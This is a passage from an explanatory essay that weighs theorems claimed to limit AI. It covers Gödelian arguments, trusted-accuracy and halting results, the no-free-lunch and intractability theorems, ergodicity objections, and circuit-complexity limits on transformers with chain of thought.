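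The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematical understanding does not follow any algorithm and looked for an explanation in physical processes in the brain that no computer could simulate.

### Can people know that their reasoning is consistent?

The second step is acceptable for a machine that only states theorems. It needs more care with a language model, which runs on exact rules but sometimes asserts falsehoods and contradicts itself. If the system is taken to be everything the model might assert, it is inconsistent, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. Turing made this point in a 1947 lecture, saying that several theorems show, more or less, that an infallible machine cannot be intelligent, but that they don't limit a machine that isn't expected to be infallible.

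Most critics attack the fourth step. Gödel's proof shows only that *if* the system is consistent, G is true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, in reply to an earlier version of the argument, that the machine can prove this conditional too. To assert G itself, the person has to know that the system is consistent, and Putnam thought this unlikely for a very complicated machine. A system that models a whole human mind would be more complicated than any that logicians have studied.

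Defenders can answer that people do recognise the consistency of some systems. Few mathematicians doubt, for example, that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. In the version of the argument given in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to the idea of conscious machines, no sufficiently expressive system can prove its own consistency, but people with insight can intuit the consistency of many such systems. But Lucas needs to recognise the consistency of the particular system that supposedly models him, and that system may not be among the many. Experts have also been wrong about much simpler systems. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the logic on which Gottlob Frege had tried to found arithmetic. Alonzo Church, of the Church–Turing thesis, published a system of logic in 1932 that two of his students proved inconsistent three years later.

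Lucas anticipated the objection that people are inconsistent. He said that their contradictions are mistakes, which they withdraw when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent formal system can prove anything. Careful people do behave this way, but a program can also withdraw one of two conflicting statements when it detects the conflict, so the habit does not separate people from machines.

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf worked out that the argument supports only a weaker conclusion. Either a person is not a machine, or a person is a machine but cannot find out which one or cannot know that the machine is consistent. Gödel's theorem is compatible with both possibilities. The second is not far-fetched, since people don't know the program of their own minds, if they have one.

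This kind of inability implies little about intelligence, as the philosopher C. H. Whiteley showed with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Anyone else can see that it is true and say so, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Nobody would infer that he was less intelligent than other people, because the sentence was constructed specifically for him, just as G is constructed for one particular system.

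### Penrose's answers

Penrose accepts that individual mathematicians make mistakes, but replies that they can recognise and correct them, and that his argument concerns what mathematicians can establish beyond doubt in principle. He also finds it implausible that they rely on an algorithm whose soundness they cannot know. Evolution would have had to produce that algorithm in people who needed to hunt and build shelters, and who gained nothing from being able to do advanced mathematics. He argues that evolution is more likely to have produced a general capacity for understanding.

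This argument makes an algorithm designed specifically for mathematics look unlikely. It is less effective against a general learning method that people later applied to mathematics. Such a method could be useful and mostly reliable without being sound in every case.

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a new argument meant to work without inspecting the machine. A mathematician supposes that a program F produces all her firm mathematical beliefs. She regards these beliefs as true, so on this supposition F makes no errors. The larger system of F plus the supposition should then make no errors either, so its Gödel statement must be true. But she has just derived that statement from the supposition, so the larger system can derive it too, which contradicts Gödel's theorem. She concludes that F does not produce these beliefs.

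The philosopher David Chalmers replied in 1995 that her being certain that all her firm beliefs are true leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not she is a machine. If so, the contradiction is a reason to give up that certainty and doesn't count against the supposition about F.

In the same year the logician Solomon Feferman criticised Penrose's handling of the technical details. He also doubted that the dispute had much to do with how mathematicians work, since they do not find proofs by mechanically deriving consequences from axioms. Penrose accepted some of the corrections in 1996 but said that they did not undermine his argument, which requires only that mathematicians be reliable about a narrow class of statements, such as that a particular calculation never ends.

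The narrower claim is easier to believe, but it still covers everything that ideal mathematicians would accept about such calculations, and no list of past successes can establish that. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), an essay that argues against the computational theory of mind, concedes that the Gödelian argument depends on strong assumptions about ideal human insight, which opponents can reject. One of the six questions for impossibility theorems decides this dispute, namely whether people face the limit too. Lucas and Penrose need to show that people do not, and Gödel's theorem does not prove this.

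### Accurate systems that people trust

A recent theorem avoids this difficulty by treating the doubtful premise as an assumption. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025), which appeared at the computing conference FORC in 2026, defines three properties.

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
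- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every instance of a task for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The preprint *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* proves that an accurate system that people trust cannot reason at human level. It calls the first property "safe", which the later version changes to "accurate". The new term is better because a machine can do great damage without making any false claims, and a harmless machine can make many.

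The simplest version of the proof resembles Turing's. It starts with a system A that judges whether programs always stop, and that always finishes its own work. We can then write a program that runs A on the program's own code. If A outputs "always stops", the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops at once. If A is accurate, it cannot output "always stops", because that would be false, so it outputs something else and the program stops. A person who follows this reasoning can correctly say that the program stops, but A cannot.

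Anyone could run this program and watch it stop, so trust matters only in the full proof, where the new program takes inputs and there are infinitely many to check. Each input consists of a program P and a supposed record of A judging P. If the record is valid and ends with the verdict that P always stops, the new program runs P on that same input and puts "Not" in front of the result. Otherwise, it stops immediately.

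This program stops on every input as long as A's favourable verdicts are all correct, which no number of test runs could establish. People who trust A assume the verdicts are correct and can conclude that the program always stops, while others know only that it always stops *if* A is accurate. A can never give this program a favourable verdict, because someone could then feed the program its own text and the record of that verdict, and the output would have to equal itself with an extra "Not" in front.

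The theorem holds for any kind of program, including one that makes random choices, and it does not depend on infinite memory. For any time limit *T*, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not stop within *T* steps. People who trust A have a short proof of this, but A has to answer "don't know" unless it runs for almost *T* steps. The same construction applies to planning if we treat the stages of a program's run as positions and ask whether any sequence of moves leads to a stage where the program has stopped.

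They also relax the demand for perfect accuracy. If A answers "halts" in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a program, they call A calibrated when the program's true chance of halting is always within 0.25 of *p*. They then write a program that runs A on the program's own code many times, estimates whether A answers "halts" more than half the time, and does the opposite. If A answers "halts" 40% of the time, the program halts with a probability of at least 99%, far outside the permitted range of 15% to 65%. To stay calibrated, A must never answer "halts" for this program. The requirement is still strict, because A has to be calibrated on every program. A system that is right about all but a few odd programs would fail it but might still be extremely useful.

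Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that their result covers the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They defend their definition of human-level reasoning with an analogy to chess: if most players could easily solve certain positions and a machine could not, the machine would lack something people have. But unlike a chess position, which is the same for every player, the programs in the proof contain the system being tested.

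People would face the same difficulty. Suppose Alice never makes a false claim about programs, and Bob trusts her. A program prompts Alice to say whether it will stop. It loops forever if she says yes, and otherwise stops after an hour. Alice cannot say yes without being wrong, so Bob can correctly tell a friend that the program will stop. By the definition, Alice does not reason at human level, even though Bob need not be any cleverer than she is. A second machine that trusts A could do what Bob does. Panigrahy and Sharan note that developers could train a new version of A to handle the troublesome program, but that a different program would cause the new version the same trouble. They do not claim that human reasoning is superior overall.

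Here too, any argument from the theorem that AI will remain less capable than people therefore depends on whether people share the limit. The outcomes that worry people also rarely require a system to predict a program that does the opposite of whatever it predicts. A system can design a toxin or break into a bank's network without making such predictions, and it can succeed despite making some mistakes. Panigrahy and Sharan speculate that programs which call on the system that judges them may become more plausible as AI grows more general. This could matter to anyone hoping to rely on an AI that never wrongly approves a program.

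### Claims that intelligence is not computable

Other writers conclude directly that no program can have general intelligence. In *Intelligence May Not Be Computable* (American Scientist, 2019), Peter Denning and Ted Lewis rank machines by what they can learn. Level 0 is plain automation, such as a thermostat. Levels 1 to 4 are systems with handwritten rules, systems that learn from labelled examples, systems that learn without a trainer, and groups of interacting programs. Level 5 would be creative machines, and level 6 machines with understanding or awareness. Denning and Lewis found no working machine at either of the top two levels and drew the "tantalizing" conclusion that human intelligence is not computable.

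Their ranking was a reasonable summary of the technology of 2019, but it cannot support this conclusion. A task is "not computable" if no possible program can do it, whereas a list of existing machines shows only what engineers have built so far. Their doubt that autonomous software could acquire abilities rooted in social life may be justified, but it is a hypothesis about how intelligence arises.

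In *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, Mappouras and Rossides (2025) define AGI as the ability to be creative in a field in a way that unlocks new and previously unknown "functional capabilities". They claim to prove formally that no algorithm can show a functional capability that was not already present in it at the start. On their account, AI could still show the capabilities it has and combine them in different ways.

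This claim is about all algorithms in all fields, so better hardware, rough answers and easier cases would not help. Which problem the proof covers depends on what "already present" means. Denning and Lewis describe AlphaZero, a program that received only the rules of chess and learned to play at grandmaster level in nine hours by playing against itself. In one sense, this ability was present from the start, because the learning procedure led to it. But in that sense, a program that discovered a cure for cancer would also have had the capability from the start, and the theorem would not prevent the discovery. In the ordinary sense, AlphaZero gained an ability it did not have at first, which contradicts the claim.

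The exception for combinations is also very large. A computer chip can carry out every calculation by combining copies of one circuit, which outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. Even an original formal proof combines a few rules of inference. If all such results count as combinations, an AI limited to them could still do new mathematics or find a new poison. Mappouras and Rossides also discuss what their proof implies about the origins of human intelligence. If people are algorithms, the theorem applies to them as well, and their inventions must be combinations too. The theorem separates people from machines only if people are not algorithms, which requires a separate argument.

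*Will AI Succeed?* says that no argument of this type has won general acceptance the way the halting proof has, and concludes that there is no logical reason to think AI won't eventually match human intelligence. That is correct if "logical" means "based on a proof", but the lack of a proof against such AI doesn't show that anyone will succeed in building it.

The usual argument that a computer could in principle do anything a brain does is also inconclusive. Its premises are that brains are physical systems and that physical systems are computable. Landgrebe and Smith present it as the main theoretical objection to their view. The second premise is a hypothesis about nature. It has good support, since nobody has found a physical process that solves a problem no Turing machine can solve, but Penrose rejects it, and no mathematical theorem can settle whether he is right.

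## Theorems about learning from data

No program solves the halting problem. For a learning problem, a good program may exist, but the learner has to find it from a limited number of examples. Some critics believe that theorems about finding a program this way rule out human-like AI.

### No free lunch

In 1996 the mathematician David Wolpert published the result now called the no-free-lunch theorem. According to the theorem, all learning methods do equally well on cases they have not seen, if we average over every possible way of labelling the cases.

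Suppose each input is three bits, so there are eight inputs, from 000 to 111. Each has a label of 0 or 1, which allows 2⁸ = 256 labellings. A learner sees the labels of the first six inputs and has to predict the labels of the last two, 110 and 111. Whatever the six labels are, exactly four labellings agree with them, one for each way of labelling the last two inputs. The table shows how many predictions two learners get right.

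| True labels of 110 and 111 | Learner A predicts 1 and 1 | Learner B predicts 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Any other prediction also averages 50%. If all labellings are equally likely, the six known labels carry no information about the other two, so more computing power would not help. A human scientist would do no better, so the theorem gives no reason to think machines will fall short of people.

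We can also learn little from it about the actual world, where some labellings are much more common than others. In 16 of the 256 labellings, the label depends only on how many 1s the input contains. A learner that assumes this rule has already seen the label of 011, so it gives 110 the same label and has to guess only the label of 111. It is right 75% of the time on average over these 16 labellings and 48.3% over the other 240, which brings the overall average back to 50%. The assumption is an inductive bias, and it helps if the 16 labellings occur in the world more often than they would by chance.

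Most possible labellings have no pattern. Inputs of 20 bits can be labelled in 2^1,048,576 ways, but there are fewer than 2^1,000,000 programs shorter than a million bits. These programs can therefore produce fewer than one in 2^48,576 of the labellings. Describing any of the others takes nearly as much space as listing all its labels. The average in the no-free-lunch theorem is almost entirely over these patternless labellings.

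The Kolmogorov complexity of a data set is the length of the shortest program that produces it. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), Micah Goldblum and three colleagues argue that real data sets tend to have low complexity and that neural networks favour simple patterns too. They found that networks designed for images could compress data from apparently unrelated fields, which is possible only if the networks pick up some regularity in the data. Even untrained language models with random weights tended to produce simple sequences. If data from many fields is simple in this sense, one general learner may do well in all of them.

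In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2024) follows the philosopher David Hume in calling the existence of learnable patterns in the world a contingent fact about the universe. Anyone who argues that machines can't learn some part of our world therefore needs evidence about that part.

### The Ingenia theorem

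A simple pattern can still be hard to find, as ciphers show. A team led by the Dutch cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij claims to have proved that learning to behave like a person is also intractable (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*). To set up the proof, the team imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build human-like AI by machine learning, and calls this task AI-by-Learning.

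Ingenia collects pairs, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. The pairs come from a distribution *D*, and each situation *s* is a string of *n* bits. Out of a set *B* of possible behaviours, people might show those in a smaller set *B*ₛ. Ingenia must find a program *A*, no longer than *K* bits, for which

$$\Pr_{s\sim D}\left[A(s)\in B_s\right]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon(n)$$

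The fraction is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program has to beat it. The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 over some fixed power of *n*. If people would show only one of four possible behaviours, guessing succeeds 25% of the time. With a margin of 1/*n*² and situations of 100 bits, the program has to succeed only 25.01% of the time.

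The other conditions are generous too. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that the mind is a kind of computation, so a suitable program exists. They argue that if the task is intractable even under these conditions, real engineers face a harder one.

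The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone can draw as many *n*-bit strings as they like, each labeled 0 or 1. They know that either a fast program of at most *k* bits predicts every label correctly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than a coin toss, and they must determine which is true.

With unlimited computing power this would be easy, because the two cases are so far apart. For *k* = 1,000 there are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs to test, and 1,500 examples would almost certainly rule out every program that is right at most 60% of the time. That is enough data, but testing so many programs would take far too long. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the problem is NP-hard, so experts expect that no fast algorithm can solve it, even one that makes random choices.

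Van Rooij and colleagues show that a fast method M for AI-by-Learning would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels 0 and 1 as the two possible behaviours, and set *K* equal to *k*.
2. Run M on a set of examples to get a program *A*.
3. Draw new examples and count how often *A* is right.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
5. If the best program clearly beats 50%, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise answer that none does.

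If a perfect program exists, M will almost certainly find one that beats chance within a reasonable number of runs. Even if each run has only a 1% chance of success, the probability that 500 runs all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If no program of the permitted size beats chance, M cannot find one. The procedure therefore nearly always gives the right answer. A fast M would thus provide a fast method for an NP-hard problem, so if no such method exists, neither does a fast M.

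Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human-like AI is possible in principle, but they conclude that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", whose resemblance to people breaks down under careful testing. They apply this to models of language, reasoning or perception as well as to models of the whole mind. They also think engineers could not build the mind piece by piece, because a fast way to build and combine the pieces would be a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

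The online journal Neerlandistiek (2024) reports a more cautious version of the theorem from one of van Rooij's talks, in which learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This qualification is important because practical learning methods do make such assumptions.

### Human behaviour or any distribution at all

The proof requires M to work on any distribution that Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, but Ingenia needed a method for only one distribution, that of human behaviour. Guerzhoy objects that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter *D* for both. In their appendix, M has to learn "regardless of the distribution", a far stronger requirement than the one in their informal description.

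He shows the consequences by replacing human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet researchers trained a neural network to do it in 2012. In case someone replies that they somehow succeeded at an intractable task, he adds that the proof would also make a trivial task intractable, such as deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale.

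According to Guerzhoy, the theorem shows only that no fast method can learn every distribution that a fast program can generate. Theorists have known something close to this since the 1980s. The theorem does not establish that human behaviour is hard to learn, just as the existence of hard formulas does not establish that a particular formula is hard to solve. Satisfiability is NP-complete in general, but a fast method exists for formulas whose clauses each contain at most two variables, such as the example with A, B and C in the section on hard search problems.

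Clean data and a low standard make Ingenia's task easier than real engineering, but having to cope with every distribution makes it harder. Nobody has shown that the task is still easier overall, so its difficulty can't be treated as a minimum for the difficulty of real engineering.

Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that their distributions are not completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to generate them. Guerzhoy cites a social-media post in which van Rooij implies that this restriction matters. The restriction is sensible if the mind is a fast computation, but it still allows gibberish that no person would produce, as well as the outputs of cryptographic hash functions, which scramble a text so thoroughly that nobody can recover it from the result.

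A defender of the proof could argue that human behaviour includes such outputs, since a patient person can calculate a hash with pen and paper. Guerzhoy replies that the written steps, or computer code for the same calculation, would make the function easier to learn if the data included them. A person who saw only the inputs and outputs could not learn the function either, so a machine that failed to learn it would be behaving like a human.

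Guerzhoy's reply has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. In a later workshop paper that lists the reply, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) also argues from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing them is an intractable problem, he argues, then either P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place.

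This argument overlooks that "intractable" describes how the required effort grows with the size of a problem. One success, after billions of years, is little evidence of how the effort grows. The travelling-salesman problem, for example, is hard even though an instance with 85,900 cities has been solved exactly. Ingenia also has to learn from samples of human behaviour, which evolution did not.

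Van Rooij and colleagues have not proved that the distribution of human behaviour is hard to learn, and Guerzhoy acknowledges that he has not proved it is easy. He thinks a proof of hardness would need to define "human-like" mathematically and account for the inductive biases of actual learning methods. A network designed for images, for instance, checks every part of a picture for the same small patterns, which suits photographs.

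Van Rooij and colleagues rightly object when companies call human-level AI inevitable, since nobody can prove that a known procedure will produce it. They require such a proof from anyone who claims the search for it is bound to succeed, but a forecaster who thinks success is merely likely needs only good evidence.

Their statement that existing systems fail to capture human behaviour "even approximately" is also hard to accept, because language models clearly meet the theorem's low standard on at least one large body of human behaviour, which is writing. If a model chooses the next word from 50,000 possibilities and only one counts as right, random guessing succeeds once in 50,000 attempts. A model that was right once in 100 attempts would beat chance by a factor of 500, and current models do much better than that. This does not refute a theorem about ever longer situations, and the models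 may still differ from people in many important ways.

The theorem also counts only human-like behaviour as success. It would not count a chess program's winning move as a success if no person would play it. So even a flawless proof that machines can't learn to imitate people would put no limit on systems that learn by trial and error with a checker testing each attempt, as in the mathematics training described earlier.

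Van Rooij's advice to psychologists doesn't depend on the theorem. "We can't rely on AI as if it's a cheat code," she says in Radboud University's *De sociale psychologie onderzoekt zichzelf, en nu wél goed*. Even a system that matched people's answers perfectly might produce them in a quite different way, so a researcher who treated it as a model of the mind could be badly misled.

### Averages over time and averages over people

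The Ingenia theorem assumes that human behaviour has a fixed distribution from which an engineer can draw examples. Landgrebe and Smith deny this, writing in the first edition of their book that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material" for language. Their Buffalo colleague William Rapaport quotes the line in a critical review, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023).

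In their October 2026 restatement, Landgrebe and Smith base this claim on ergodicity, which the first section introduced informally. For a quantity *X* that changes over time, such as a person's wealth, the exact condition is

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

The left side is the average of *X* over time in a single run, and the right side is the average over all possible runs. If the two differ, or if the average over time never converges, the process is non-ergodic.

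In the gamble from the first section, which multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, the gap between average and typical wealth grows quickly. A player who starts with $100 is equally likely to have $225, $90, $90 or $36 after two rounds. The average is $110.25, although three of the four outcomes are losses. After 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, but the typical player, who has won 50 rounds and lost 50, has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players end up with more than they started with.

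Landgrebe and Smith are concerned with real complex systems, such as a person or a society, whose parts depend on one another, whose behaviour depends on context, and whose set of possible states keeps changing. They conclude that, in use, a machine will always encounter cases that its training data did not represent.

They may be right, but a non-ergodic process can be easy to learn, as the fixed rule of the gamble suggested. In an even simpler case, someone picks at random between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin and tosses it forever. This process is non-ergodic because half the tosses are heads when averaged over all possible runs, but any single run is all heads or all tails. A learner who has seen one toss can still predict all the others.

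An ergodic process can also cause the trouble that Landgrebe and Smith describe. For example, a market might switch at random between calm and panic, spending about a year in each. Its averages settle down over centuries, but a program trained on a few calm months will do badly when the panic starts. How well a program does depends on how the conditions of use differ from those of training, and ergodicity is a poor guide to that.

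### When conditions change after training

Researchers call such a difference distribution shift, and some kinds do more damage than others. Suppose the courier from the first section starts making longer trips. Only the inputs have changed, so a model that has learned the true relation between distance and time will still work, but a model that fits only the short trips may fail badly. If the city instead lowers its speed limit, the relation itself changes, and the old records will mislead any learner, human or machine, until new ones come in.

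How much a shift matters depends on how common the new cases are and how badly the model does on them. Suppose a model is wrong on 2% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 10% of its cases are unfamiliar, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%. If 60% are unfamiliar, it is 30.8%. An error rate of 6.8% might be acceptable in a program that suggests films, but not in one that prescribes drugs. A model that did well in training can have either error rate in use, so people have to measure the rate for each use and keep measuring it.

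As evidence from practice, Landgrebe and Smith say that AI-written code is full of errors and doesn't take into account the overall design of the software, which raises maintenance costs and sometimes causes outages. In a footnote they add that language models are "very effective and efficient" in software engineering when people review the output carefully. This suggests that the models have limits but don't fail on every new program.

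Landgrebe and Smith also reject an argument for AI that rests on the universal approximation theorems. These theorems apply to any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any permitted error above zero, some neural network with a single middle layer matches the function to within that error on every input in the set. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training on limited data will find it. They are right, so the theorems don't prove that machines can learn to do whatever people do.

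They also argue that the theorems assume a fixed function, while the right response in human affairs keeps changing. This is less convincing, because many changing rules become fixed once the input includes enough of the context. The right answer to "What day is it?" changes daily, but it is a fixed function of the question and the date. Language models can take in a lot of context, such as recent news or the earlier part of a conversation. But a long context almost never occurs twice, so the model has to pick out the features that matter. Whether it can do this depends on its inductive bias and its training, and no theorem settles this for human affairs in general.

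### Does AI need a copy of the brain?

The first edition of Landgrebe and Smith's book includes the premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. Rapaport objects that AI needs only something equivalent in function. Two programs can sort the same list by different methods and produce the same result, but an emulation would also have to follow the same steps. An AI also doesn't have to match any particular person. It would only have to fall somewhere within the wide range of human ability.

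Rapaport also questions their claim that AGI is mathematically impossible. They compare this with the halting problem but offer no comparable proof. In his view, their evidence shows at most that no known mathematical method can fully model a complex system. To support the stronger claim that no future method could, they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary revolution in mathematics would ever come. Rapaport answers that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either. That is a fair reply to an argument from authority, though it gives no reason to expect such a revolution.

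Rapaport is more persuasive when he questions whether AI needs full models at all. Landgrebe and Smith say that self-driving cars would need the reliability of a mathematical proof. People don't drive that reliably, and Rapaport suggests comparing how many serious accidents self-driving cars and human drivers have instead. He notes that engineers built steam engines even though nobody can fully model turbulence. He also quotes the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that every model must leave things out because anyone who tried to take in everything would be unable to act.

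These objections remove the need to copy the brain, but suitable data is still hard to obtain. If developers use samples of human behaviour to train a program that is functionally equivalent to the brain, Landgrebe and Smith can repeat their argument that such samples will never cover future behaviour.

### People learn from the same world

A child, too, has only a limited past to learn from and never sees a sample of the future. Yet Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. If they are right, an irregular world does not by itself prevent a physical system from coping with new situations.

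Something about the brain must then explain the difference. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they don't appeal to a soul. They hold that no mathematics people could invent, including the huge implicit models that training produces, will ever capture what the brain does. But evolution produced brains without a mathematical theory of them, and developers train networks without knowing in advance what method a network will end up using. Feasible training may still never find a method as good as the brain's, but the irregularity of the world doesn't establish that it won't, because brains developed in that same world.

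They add that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But the person whose brain was simulated could not predict that environment either. If the simulation responded to events as well as she did, it would have human-level intelligence without forecasting any better than she could. Their earlier point, that nobody could take the measurements such a simulation requires, is a much better objection.

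An adult who handles an emergency well has years of experience and a brain that evolution shaped over millions of years, so "without any preparation" is also too generous a description of people. People make mistakes under distribution shift too. Visitors to London from countries where traffic keeps right often look the wrong way before crossing the street, so the city paints instructions on the road.

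In the second edition of their book, Landgrebe and Smith argue more specifically that no relevant training data could ever be available for practical intelligence, the kind that works below the level of consciousness. Text does contain little of this knowledge, since most people who can ride a bicycle can't explain how they keep their balance. But "ever" is too strong, because a robot can record its own movements and their results as it tries to ride. Such attempts are slow and break equipment, so this data will be much harder to collect than text.

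## Theorems about language models

The theorems about learning apply to every kind of learner, but other theorems apply only to the transformer, the neural network design behind current language models. These theorems concern what a transformer can compute after training, so they hold however much data it was trained on.

### What happens in a single pass

A transformer first turns each token of the input into a list of numbers, then changes these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position take in information from the text up to that point. For position *i*, the transformer gives each available position *j* a score *s*ᵢⱼ for its relevance and mixes their contents using the weights

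$$\alpha_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Three positions with scores of 2, 0 and 0, for example, get weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

A layer handles all positions at the same time, which lets developers spread the training over thousands of chips. But each layer needs the output of the one below it, so a model with 100 layers does 100 rounds of work, whether the input has ten tokens or 100,000. One run through all the layers, called a pass, produces one new token.

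Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰ in one pass. These are the problems that circuits of simple gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates polynomial in the input's length. Each gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 if the count reaches a certain threshold. They assume that the number of digits the transformer uses in its calculations grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. This allows more than real models need, since they use a fixed number of digits.

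Most experts believe that TC⁰ leaves out many problems that fast programs can solve, such as solving a system of linear equations exactly. Nobody has proved this, so the limit depends on a conjecture, as the limits based on P ≠ NP do. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that their result covers only exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, and that it does not apply to a model that reads its own output. Chatbots do this, since each new token becomes part of the input for the next pass.

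### Five balls and a long list of swaps

*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives a simple example of a problem that a language model probably cannot solve in a single pass. Five balls, A to E, lie in positions 1 to 5, and a text describes a series of swaps. The task is to work out where a certain ball ends up.

| Step | Order of the balls |
|---|---|
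| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap positions 4 and 2 | C D E B A |

Ball A ends up in position 5. Tracking the swaps one at a time is easy, even for a long sequence, but doing it all at once is hard because the order of the swaps matters. Tracking a light switch is much easier. To find out whether it is on after a thousand instructions to flip it or leave it alone, we only need to count the flips, and threshold gates are good at counting.

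We can also handle the swaps partly in parallel by combining the first with the second, the third with the fourth and so on, then repeatedly combining the results in pairs. A thousand swaps take ten rounds and a million take twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but a transformer's number of layers is fixed.

Problems that circuits can solve in this way, with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, form the class NC¹. The five-ball problem is one of the hardest in NC¹. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) uses it as a test case because every other tracking problem in this family can be converted into it. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as experts think, no transformer can solve the five-ball problem in one pass for lists of every length. Problems with four balls or fewer have a shortcut based on counting.

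Typical lists are hard too, unlike typical instances of many NP-hard problems. Anyone can disguise a difficult list as a random one by adding a random rearrangement after each step and undoing it at the start of the next, so a method that worked on random lists would also work on the difficult one.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many rearrangements of five objects small transformers can track in a single pass. The models were trained on random rearrangements drawn from the 60 that an even number of swaps can produce. Each model had a limit, which rose with the number of layers. Models with two layers could track about 8 rearrangements, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110.

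Other designs can avoid the limit. Merrill and colleagues found that a recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and updates a memory as it goes, can learn the task with a single layer. But reading in sequence makes the network harder to train on many chips at once. Merrill and colleagues also proved that several newer designs that look recurrent have much the same limit as the transformer.

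### Writing the state down

A transformer can also overcome the limit by writing down the order of the balls after every swap, as in the table above. Each pass then only has to read the latest order from the text and apply one swap.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. A transformer that writes *T* intermediate steps can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. It writes the output of one gate at each step, and later steps look up the values they need. In the paper's experiments with five objects, small models without a chain of thought usually got about 20% of the answers right, no better than guessing one of five positions. With a chain, they learned the task. Just showing the models the intermediate results during training did not have the same effect.

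How much a chain of thought adds depends on how its length grows with the input. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves the results in the table for an input of *n* tokens.

| Steps written | Example for *n* = 1,000 | What a transformer can then solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | 10 | Little more than without a chain |
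| About *n* | 1,000 | Any tracking problem with a fixed number of possible states |
| A fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² | 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems in P |

Chains of the length in the last row can replace any polynomial-time program, but they cannot solve NP-hard problems in general unless P equals NP. Merrill and Sabharwal assume a slightly idealised transformer to prove what chains can do, and they warn that running a large model for so many steps is probably impractical.

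These theorems establish that suitable settings of a model's numbers exist, but not that training will find them. He and colleagues also gave the five-object problem to Qwen3-32B, a publicly available reasoning model, describing it in words as a series of rotations. With its full chain of thought, the model correctly answered 62% of the problems with four rotations and 29% of those with eight. Without a chain, it never got more than 3% right, even with four rotations. The theorem about single passes cannot explain this failure, because a specially trained model with two layers can track eight rearrangements, and Qwen3-32B has 64 layers. The cause must have been something about its training or the wording of the problem.

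The content of the chain matters as well as its length. When He and colleagues replaced the chains of their small models with meaningless filler, accuracy fell from 100% to chance. In four larger models, the same change lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by 52 to 60 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of a chain made almost no difference, because the model only had to find the sentence that gave the answer.

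### A language model as a universal computer

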